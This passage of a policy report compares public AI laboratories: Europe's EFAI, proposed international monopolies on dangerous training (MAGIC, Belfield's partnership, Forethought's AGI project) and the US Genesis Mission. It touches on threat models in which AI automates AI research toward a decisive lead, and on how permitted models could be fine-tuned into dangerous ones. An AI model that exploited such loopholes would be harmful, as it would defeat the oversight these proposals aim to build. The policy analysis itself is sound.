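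Telecompaper expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027. That would be four to seven months after the launch, compared with the ten months EuroHPC needed after the Commission proposed it. EFAI first needs a legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). At least three member states must apply to form one, and the Commission approves it. EFAI already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

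### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

A year has 8,760 hours, so one chip that never stopped would supply 8,760 GPU-hours. The number of chips behind EFAI's yearly allowance is therefore:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

CFG's blueprint called for 200,000 superchips with two GPUs each, or 400,000 GPUs. At the blueprint's assumed 80% use, its laboratory would have about 2.8 billion GPU-hours a year, or 28 times EFAI's allowance.

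The types of chip may also differ, and this could matter more than the rate of use. The blueprint's costs are based on a recent Nvidia design, while many of Europe's public supercomputers contain older chips that do several times less work in an hour. The states' promise is counted in GPU-hours, so they could meet it with older or newer chips. The real gap will be much wider than 28 to one if EFAI gets its hours on the older chips, and narrower if it gets them on chips newer than the blueprint's.

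The allowance is still large by academic standards, equal to more than a third of all the AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers when CFG drew up its plan. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI's allowance would cover about 35 runs of that size each year, although developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments before the final run. That is enough to test many new architectures at a substantial scale, but not to compete with companies that were ordering hundreds of thousands of superchips two years earlier.

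Money for staff may be the tighter limit. Spread over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year. At the blueprint's average of €500,000 per person, that would employ 400 people if EFAI spent it on nothing else, compared with the 3,000 that CFG wanted. A laboratory of 400 good researchers could do important work, but its directors would have to choose only a few problems.

### Open science at a summit about winning

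EFAI's founders launched it at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, which President Macron organised. Most of the summit was about industry. Eight companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, presented joint projects. Kitson (2026) writes in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* that the summit's purpose was to close the gap with the United States and China. Macron told the closing session that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency published a separate appeal, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), on the same day as the EFAI communiqué.

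Macron was speaking about Europe's whole AI effort, so it would be unfair to treat his words as EFAI's mandate. The summit gave the competitive work mainly to companies. Mistral and ASML are to develop computing capacity for cutting-edge models, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML are to set up chip design centres. Another 80 companies brought roughly 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, three times EFAI's opening budget. The communiqué similarly calls for Europe to keep supporting its existing companies and also launch EFAI for longer-term research.

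Yet the communiqué also justifies EFAI by the need for technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to develop and run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous.

Sovereignty can be a more limited aim than winning. A government could list the services that hospitals, power grids and ministries must be able to run if a foreign supplier withdraws, and an auditor could check the list. But if the replacement must be as good as the foreign product, it has to improve whenever that product does, and the aim is no longer limited. The founders have not said which kind of sovereignty EFAI should pursue.

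Open science makes sovereignty harder to achieve. If EFAI publishes a better architecture, American and Chinese companies can use it too, and they have more chips. Google's researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Europe would still gain trained researchers, early knowledge and perhaps some start-ups. But a government that wanted an exclusive lead would soon question the laboratory's decision to publish its best ideas.

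EFAI has nevertheless adopted CERN's openness, in a field where results can be worth billions. The American chip company AMD is a founding partner, so the project is far from strictly independent. The founders seem willing to accept that dependence as long as the laboratory and its researchers are in Europe.

### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? RAISE has to deliver grants, training and computing time, all of which an auditor can count, but these are continuing services. EFAI has to deliver a working laboratory, which an outsider could visit, and then breakthroughs and start-ups, for which the communiqué's stated aims provide no test of completion. The five years of private funding set a natural date for a review.

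2. What may it not build or do? RAISE's scientific purpose keeps most of its money away from general-purpose AI, though "science for AI" leaves some room for it. EFAI's non-profit status restricts what it can do with its income, and open science restricts secrecy. Neither rule sets a level of capability at which training must stop. Openness could even add to the danger if a model or method turned out to be harmful, so EFAI will need a rule for what it holds back.

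3. Who can widen the mission? For RAISE, probably a majority of the EU's member states. EFAI's members could act with far fewer. EU law gives the states in an EDIC a majority of the votes however much the private partners pay, so if the laboratory takes that form, Schwarz Digits and AMD could not change its purpose by themselves. They could decline to renew their funding, which for a laboratory with this budget would be a serious threat.

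4. What money and compute does it have? RAISE has €107 million for its pilot and access to machines that others control. EFAI has the promise of more than €1 billion and the equivalent of about 11,400 chips. Neither could train a model to match the leading companies' best. The states could change that for EFAI by giving it a large share of a gigafactory, and they would not need to rewrite its scientific aims to do so.

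5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? American and Chinese developers are ahead already, and both projects are partly a response to that. RAISE's networks could carry on with their science whatever happened abroad. EFAI's researchers could do the same if their governments let them, but Macron told the summit that Europeans had no choice except to accelerate.

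## An international project with sole rights to the most dangerous AI

RAISE and EFAI will work alongside companies that may train any system they can afford. Some researchers and campaigners want states to agree that only a joint international project may train the most dangerous systems. Everyone else would have to stay within a limit that inspectors could check. The project would have no lawful competitors, which would remove one pressure on a public laboratory. But the proposals mainly limit outsiders, and some hardly restrict the project itself.

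### Moving all large training runs into one facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the strictest proposal. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would impose a global moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else, but would not restrict narrow AI.

In *Taking control*, a paper first published with Akash Wasil, Miotti (2023) proposes that only MAGIC could train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between that threshold and a second, lower one, companies could train systems if they first gave a regulator positive evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence, so regulators might have to bar companies from training in this range too. MAGIC would not interfere below the lower threshold.

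MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency and quickly halting training or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would rehearse it, for example by getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a training run of that size takes about 700,000 GPU-hours. EFAI's planned allowance of 100 million GPU-hours a year would cover it in less than three days. Under this rule, EFAI would have to keep its experiments below the threshold or hand the larger ones to MAGIC.

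*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, adds a timetable. National laws would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement stable, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD.

Enforcing any such threshold would take extensive measures, and *The Closing Window* (2026) lists the main ones. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, install devices that detect forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and let other states verify all of this. The research restrictions may be the hardest to accept in a free society, but without them the threshold would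 soon weaken, for the same reason that a fixed spending cap does.

Some people who share the fears of MAGIC's proponents also object that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international consortium doesn't either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, therefore includes no joint AGI project in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴.

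Miotti partly answers this by having MAGIC begin with research on control and build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but they did not.

### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies build frontier AI together. This project could begin without a world treaty. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too much military value and is too easy to steal. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership.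 Allies share the cost and get access according to what they contribute. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would grow in five phases. The governments would first agree on money, partners and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot, with tests before, during and after training. If the pilot succeeded, they would buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model, then decide every year or two whether to do so again. In the fourth phase, private and national developers would join. In the fifth, the partnership would make agreements with adversaries, who might inspect the project or receive information about its training runs.

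The fourth phase would create something close to a monopoly without a ban. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, while licensed companies would get older ones. This approach needs much less new law than MAGIC, but it works only while the partners control the supply of advanced chips and the best AI still requires enormous numbers of them. Belfield says his scenarios depend on the second condition.

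Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. Several of those first places depend on allies being able to restrain the US government, but Belfield expects it to make the decisions, consulting allies without giving them formal votes. Allies could complain or leave, but if one left, the cluster it had helped pay for would stay in the United States, where Belfield would put it.

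The plan has no upper limit on capability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, 20 times MAGIC's threshold. He thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030, in a data centre requiring hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He explicitly describes a project on the path to AGI and counts a clear lead over China among its benefits, so the allies would still be racing, though with better means of slowing down.

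### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, would give the allies votes. The main idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries should have real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day.

The precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed foreign ground stations. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The American share of the vote was 60.1% at first and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed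 a further 12.5% from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits in return for allied help and legitimacy. It is weaker evidence that such a country would keep its promises about AGI. The United States gave up its majority in a telephone and television service, which is a much smaller concession than giving up control of a technology that might bring a decisive advantage. A country with AGI might also no longer need its allies' consent. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its technical data, which would be reckless for an AGI project.

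Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they are essential to producing advanced chips. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, even if they did not join, and new members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. China could join, though not as a founder.

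The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half its data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and divide the keys, so that no country could take the models for itself.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as releasing a model or changing the values trained into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions only the votes. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone under the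 draft's wording. The requirement for founders' consent is therefore the allies' main protection.

MacAskill does not expect to pursue this research further, and has become more hesitant about the project since he wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that progress will be slower once AI improves its own software, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI, either of which would weaken the case for a monopoly.

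### A monopoly on fewer training runs

A rule based only on compute stops a great deal of useful work along with the dangerous kind. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower one. The joint project would have a monopoly only on training that meets both of these conditions:

- it uses more than a set amount of compute, which the draft treaty puts at 10²⁷ FLOP; and
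- it aims at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

He worries most about the automation of AI research. Once AI can do all of this research, he expects each generation of AI to build the next one faster, until people have no time to respond and a small lead becomes a decisive advantage.

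The compute threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. EFAI would need its entire allowance for about seven years to do one run of that size on H100 chips, so a laboratory like it could continue its work under the rule, which is meant for a handful of companies and governments.

A company that wanted to exceed the threshold for a harmless purpose could face one of two sets of rules. The first would require a licence, which the joint project would grant if it trusted the company and the company accepted oversight and promised not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. The second would require no permission but would make it a crime to build a large AI system that meaningfully improved that automation. MacAskill considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Under the second, legality would also depend on what the finished model could do, whatever its makers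 intended.

Inspectors could test a model's abilities at regular intervals during training, or companies could be required to employ the project's supervisors. A company that broke the rule could lose the right to train any more models, and its managers could go to prison. MacAskill thinks few companies would take the risk when they could make large profits from permitted AI.

He also wants governments to pay for helpful AI, which would make differential development part of the international project. His examples include systems that forecast events, analyse policy, identify agreements that would benefit both sides, or help officials learn quickly about a new technology. Governments could give grants to companies that develop such systems and prizes to those that succeed. They could also make advance purchase commitments, in which they promise, before a system exists, to pay a fixed sum for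 access if it meets an agreed standard. The company would bear the risk of failure but know that it had a customer if its system met the standard.

### Three imagined training runs

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that finds cancer in medical scans. The run is over the compute threshold but has no dangerous aim, so the hospitals could go ahead with a licence, whereas MAGIC would have forbidden it. Inspectors would check that the model was not also learning to do AI research.

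This case is easy but unusual. Miotti gives cancer detection as an example of research that does not depend on ever larger models. The hospitals would be more likely to need that much compute if they wanted a general assistant that could also read journals and write programs to analyse patients' records, but then the case would start to resemble the next one.

A software company with no interest in AI research uses the same amount of compute to train a coding model to sell to banks and game studios. But much of AI research consists of writing, running and correcting software, so a model that can do this for a bank can also do it for an AI laboratory. A rule based on the model's abilities would probably reserve the training run for the joint project, while a rule based on stated purpose would allow it, along with any other run whose developer states a harmless purpose.

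To be useful, the rule has to apply to models based on what they can do. This makes the monopoly much wider than it first appears. The leading general-purpose models all write code, so the monopoly would probably cover any successor above the threshold unless its developer gave up coding, one of its most valuable uses. MacAskill argues that industry would accept his rule more readily than a complete ban, but for companies whose models write code, the two might not differ much.

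The third developer is a small team that uses 10²³ FLOP to train a model for designing dangerous pathogens. About 100 H100 chips could do this in a month. The rule lists this purpose, but the run is ten thousand times too small for the monopoly to apply. Only other laws could stop the team. MIRI's treaty would at least require monitoring, because it covers clusters of more than 16 such chips and runs above 10²² FLOP.

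The gap exists because the rule applies only when both conditions are met. For pathogens, governments could drop the compute threshold and forbid work with that aim at any scale. But they would then have to watch many biology laboratories and small companies, and MacAskill's argument that the rule is enforceable depends on having only a few developers to watch.

### Drawing the line and keeping models behind it

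One reader of MacAskill's note for Forethought doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. The note had argued that the line need not be precise, since fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. The comparison works for developers who deliberately deceive inspectors, but less well for the coding company, which is open about its product and wants to know whether it will be legal before spending billions on it. Courts would also find it harder to recover a copied model than to make a fraudster repay money.

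Regulators could replace the vague word with a measurement. They might give two groups of engineers the same AI research tasks, let only one group use the new model, and forbid the model if it sped up the work by more than a fixed amount. Like a speed limit, this limit would be somewhat arbitrary but still useful. The harder problem is that today's coding models might already exceed any limit low enough to matter.

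The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one which passes is not necessarily dangerous (reported in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). A cancer model that cannot write a working program should therefore get its licence without much trouble. But test results can change with the wording of the questions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

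Retraining is another difficulty, and MacAskill acknowledges that it might defeat the whole approach. Developers often adapt a finished model by training it a little more, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose a customer obtains the hospitals' model and spends 10²³ FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the original compute, teaching it to do AI research. If the rule counts each training run separately, the customer is far below the threshold.

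Counting the compute of all the runs together would formally close this loophole, but inspectors would still have to find the customer. It would be more practical to require licensed developers to keep their large models on their own computers and sell access to them, so that they can control any retraining. Inspectors could also try to retrain each model themselves before approving it. The draft treaty requires the joint project's own models to be practically impossible to turn into unsafe ones, but does not clearly apply the same standard to outside companies. It should, because a monopoly on dangerous training offers little protection if anyone can buy a permitted model and retrain it into a dangerous one.

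### Red lines before laboratories

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opposes all of these proposals on political grounds. It argues that governments might realistically set up a new laboratory, but that the laboratory's models would be two or three generations behind those of the leading companies and it would do little for safety. The post says that a pause on dangerous AI, together with a merger of the leading companies, would do much more, but considers this unrealistic because the companies' chief executives have too much ego and even Mistral would resist being absorbed.

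The author would start with an international agreement on red lines, which are things no AI developer may do, and follow it with an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer developed similarly, with political agreement first and stricter technical controls later. This argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence has more reason to want a laboratory.

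Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, governments have neither a binding global treaty nor a merged project, so the lack of progress does not show which is easier to achieve. An inspection body also does not guarantee compliance. Lawfare examines the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart in Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that plans for an AI version must account for the difficulties they met there.

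The strongest part of the objection concerns sequence. A monopoly works only if outsiders stop building the most dangerous AI and someone can check that they have stopped, so verification must come first. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare verification measures. This work would be useful even if the two countries never started a joint project.

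Supporters of a joint project reply that it can reward states for complying, while a ban requires them to give something up. Under Forethought's draft treaty, countries that followed the rules would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Another reply, in the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, is that membership removes a country's incentive to develop frontier AI of its own.

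This argument is persuasive for countries that could not build AGI anyway, but less so for China. Half of the 10% reserved for well-behaved countries would be divided equally among them and the other half by population, so China would receive about 1% of the project free and could buy more. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would want much better terms before it gave up its own programme. Sharing benefits also does not require a joint laboratory, because a treaty can offer them, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology. The LessWrong author would support a pause combined with a merger if governments and companies seriously offered one, so the disagreement is mostly about what to ask for now.

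### When the joint project builds AGI

A monopoly can tightly restrict everyone else while leaving the project itself almost unrestricted, so some proposals also cap what the project may do. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, reserves very high-risk AI for a joint laboratory and forbids extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures exist.

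| Proposal | What only the joint project may train | Limit on the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge | Above 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Evidence of safety before building |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Very high-risk AI | No extreme-risk AI until it can be made safe |
| Belfield | Eventually, most or all of the largest runs | Government decisions between stages |
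| MacAskill | Above 10²⁷ FLOP with a dangerous aim | A safety policy that members agree later |

Bilge's laboratory has a fully bounded mission because an inspector could check its ceiling. For the proposals in the middle rows, the limit depends on someone's judgment that a system is safe, so it could hold for decades or give way in a crisis. MacAskill's project is bounded only in who controls it and how they may use the results. It "eventually builds superintelligence", and its training runs would be three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He accepts faster progress in order to gain a lead that would let the project slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

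A project instructed to build AGI is not bounded in what it may make, however many countries vote on it. Voting rules may still prevent one country from misusing the AGI, which is MacAskill's main aim. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further and proposes letting states halt dangerous work through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by acting alone. These powers are also meant to restrain the international body that controls most of the compute, but they would let nervous governments stop it by mistake.

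### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? MAGIC would deliver methods for controlling AI and could go on to build advanced systems. Belfield's partnership would deliver one frontier model after another. MacAskill's would deliver AGI, and an expert committee could rule on when it had arrived. The members would then have up to five years to agree permanent terms, with a final deadline of 2045, but the work would continue towards superintelligence.

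2. What may it not build or do? Bilge's laboratory has a numerical ceiling. MacAskill's draft forbids AI that is loyal to one country or one person, and requires models that cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. These are valuable restrictions on use and design, but they set no limit on general capability.

3. Who can widen the mission? MAGIC could change its own threshold. In MacAskill's draft, changes to the compute threshold are left to the project and do not appear on the list of major decisions, so as written the United States could probably make them with its 52%. Raising the threshold would narrow the monopoly, and lowering it would bring more of other countries' work under American control. The founders should move this decision to the list.

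4. What money and compute does it have? Miotti gives no budget. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that politicians would easily put even that much into one project. His plan to exceed the largest run several times over could cost up to $10 trillion, which is a strong reason to start early or to choose a project that does not have to be the biggest.

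5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? The rules are supposed to prevent this. If a country breaks them, Miotti would use sanctions and restrictions on chips, and MacAskill would cut it out of all trade in AI. Neither explains what the project should do if those measures fail. A project that already had most of the world's AI chips and an instruction to build AGI would find it easy to speed up.

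## The Genesis Mission: a US programme for AI in science

The Genesis Mission, the largest state programme for AI in science, is already running. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the US Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories. Most of the mission's projects concern subjects such as reactors, minerals and particle physics. But the department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and its first list of scientific challenges for the mission included designing and producing them faster.

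### What the order requires

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) creates a national effort to speed up the use of AI for "transformative scientific discovery focused on pressing national challenges". The opening paragraph places this seemingly bounded mission in "a race for global technology dominance" and compares its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary runs the mission, while the president's science adviser provides overall leadership and coordinates other agencies. The order gives the secretary six main deadlines.

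| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the federal computers, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to show the new platform working on at least one challenge |
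| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The secretary must also review and update the list of challenges every year. The order has no end date, so new challenges can replace finished ones indefinitely.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority. They describe the early tasks as mostly coordination and planning. Only the Department of Energy has specific duties, and anything much larger depends on Congress, other agencies and companies.

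The mission's best-known aim, to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, appears in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) but not in the order. Doubling would take growth of about 7.2% a year, but the department's statement of the aim gives no measure of productivity or starting level. The annual reports must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publications are the easiest of these to count and probably the worst guide to productivity, because scientists with AI could write twice as many papers without learning twice as much. It would be better to choose some problems in advance and compare how long similar teams take to solve them with and without the mission's tools.

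### How the platform works

Those tools make up the American Science and Security Platform, which the order says includes supercomputers, secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation tools, scientific datasets, automated laboratories, and foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large AI model that researchers can adapt to many tasks after its initial training.

Many of these parts already existed in separate laboratories. The American Science Cloud, a shared software layer, connects them. According to Department of Energy slides for applicants, the cloud lets a researcher find a dataset, move it to a suitable machine, train or run a model there, and have AI agents manage these steps. A separate group of teams, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, writes reusable software for the models.

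A project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory illustrates how such a system can work. Chemists there want to recover valuable metals from waste by precipitation, which makes a dissolved metal separate out as a solid. AI agents propose the conditions for an experiment, automated equipment helps carry it out, and the agents use the result to choose the next conditions. The Department of Energy reports that this method has recovered magnesium from waste water, samarium from one type of magnet and rare earth elements from another. It says the method can cut the search for a good process from months or years to days.

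The mission's director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he thinks AI suits problems with "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model improves as its developers make it larger and give it more data. He believes teams with such a problem should get much more computing power. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory told him that their model of nuclear and particle physics, which drew on 300 petabytes of collider data, improved in this way.

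This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it does not limit their size. Researchers whose models follow scaling laws will always have a scientific reason to want more chips, as CERN's physicists do for bigger accelerators. A larger physics model may be harmless, but the same rule applied to AI that plans and conducts research would produce increasingly capable general systems.

### Machines, companies and money

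The department is building three AI supercomputers: Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, almost nine times the number that EFAI's computing allowance represents. Even so, Gil said in February 2026 that the gap between the computing power scientists could put to use and what the laboratories had was "massive".

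Twenty-four companies signed initial agreements in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Members of the mission's consortium contribute computing power, AI services or expertise, and get access to the department's data, scientists and facilities. IFP supports this exchange as long as public scientists learn from industry and the government does not simply hand over money and data. Some of these companies are building the most capable general-purpose AI, and data and methods from a scientific programme could help them.

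The department first awarded $320 million to build the platform. It then offered $293 million for work on the challenges, through grants that are tightly bounded, unlike the mission as a whole. Phase I grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II grants $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase I team must measure whether AI gives it a real advantage, and after six to nine months the department decides whether the team may go on to Phase II.

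The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) names 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million investment in nuclear energy. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 new Phase II awards worth $159 million and put the first year's total at 297 projects. One of the new awards pays for a computer model of SPARC, an experimental fusion machine, and another for a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures.

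These sums are small compared with the mission's stated ambitions. In its slides, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) asks scientists to imagine having 200 dedicated people, unlimited frontier AI and robotic laboratories, and poses the question "What 10-year problem could you solve in 2?" It adds that the bar is "Not a pilot." If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the largest Phase I grant pays for five people for nine months, so these grants are pilots, though sensible ones.

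The total cost is unclear. Gil declined to give a figure in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). IFP found that most of the award money came from the department's regular budget, including that of its Office of Science, which spends around $8 billion a year. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the department's nuclear security agency. In the 2027 budget, the president asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis, but the House subcommittee responsible left it out of its bill. As of early July 2026, the Senate had not decided.

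Scientists outside the mission therefore have reason to watch the budget. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. His denial may be fair where Genesis has put its name on work the laboratories were already doing. But a new grant from a fixed budget leaves less money for other work, whether or not the department calls this diversion.

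### The first year's results

The metal recovery at Pacific Northwest is the most concrete result on the department's page about the challenges. The page also describes URSA, a set of AI agents at Los Alamos National Laboratory that plan research, write and run code, read papers and revise hypotheses. Researchers have used URSA to search for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments. They have also adapted it for the platform.

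Another featured result, from software called MALA, is older than the mission. MALA comes from Sandia National Laboratories and a German partner, and it won an award in 2023. It predicts the behaviour of electrons in materials more than 5,000 times faster than a standard method for systems of 2,000 atoms. The platform deserves credit for bringing MALA to more scientists, but not for the speed-up.

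The American Science Cloud opened in the summer of 2026, and the first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to it. That is good progress for a programme less than a year old. It is much too early to tell whether research has become more productive, since the Phase I teams selected in July were given nine months to produce a first assessment.

### A civilian challenge: cheaper reactors in half the time

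The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes the 26 problems the department chose in February 2026. The one on nuclear energy has unusually clear targets. AI should help companies deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50%.

Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a project that works towards both targets. Its AI agents coordinate engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction, and run simulations based on proven nuclear software. The project also uses digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep up to date with measurements from a real machine so that they can test changes on the model first. People remain involved in the decisions. Prometheus is supposed to speed up design and licensing tenfold and manufacturing threefold.

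Even if it succeeds, that may not be enough. Suppose a reactor takes four years to design and license, one year to manufacture and five years to build on site. With Prometheus, the total would be:

4 ÷ 10 + 1 ÷ 3 + 5 ≈ 5.7 years

The project would have met both of its own targets but missed the challenge's five-year target. To meet that target, the agents would also have to save about nine months on the building site, where progress depends more on concrete, welders and inspections than on software.

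Judging success fairly would require an agreed baseline, because construction times vary widely between reactors. It would also take time, because nobody can confirm a reactor's operating costs until it has run for a while. The goal of "safer" reactors has no numerical target. Regulators would need to check that faster licensing did not cause them to miss faults.

### A weapons challenge: from design to production

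The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, has eight of the 26 challenges. One aims to improve the handover of weapons from the organisations that design them to those that produce them, a process the department calls slow and inefficient.

The proposed tool is a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a digital model that covers both weapons and factories. When a designer changed a component, a fast physics model would estimate the effect on the weapon. A model of the production line would estimate whether the factory could make the part and how long it would take. AI agents would then suggest improvements to the design and the manufacturing process together, and experts would review the suggestions. The department expects to deliver new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

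Almost any saving would fit that description. But the document also mentions keeping modernisation programmes on time and within budget, which auditors could check. They could also count how often a design goes back for changes, or the months between its approval and the first finished weapon.

Reliability is harder to test. Operators who run a reactor every day will probably notice if its digital twin makes poor predictions, but nobody can routinely detonate a nuclear weapon to check a model. A partial test would be to withhold some results of past nuclear tests from the developers and see whether the model predicts them. A separate Genesis challenge is to digitise the records of those tests, which may make them easier to use in this way.

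Even complete success would not finish the job. The purpose is to deter adversaries, who will go on developing weapons of their own.

### How many of the 26 have a measurable end?

The department's descriptions of the challenges fall into five groups. Classifying some of them requires judgment, particularly those that mix a specific task with a general hope.

| Type of goal | Number | Challenges |
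|---|---|---|
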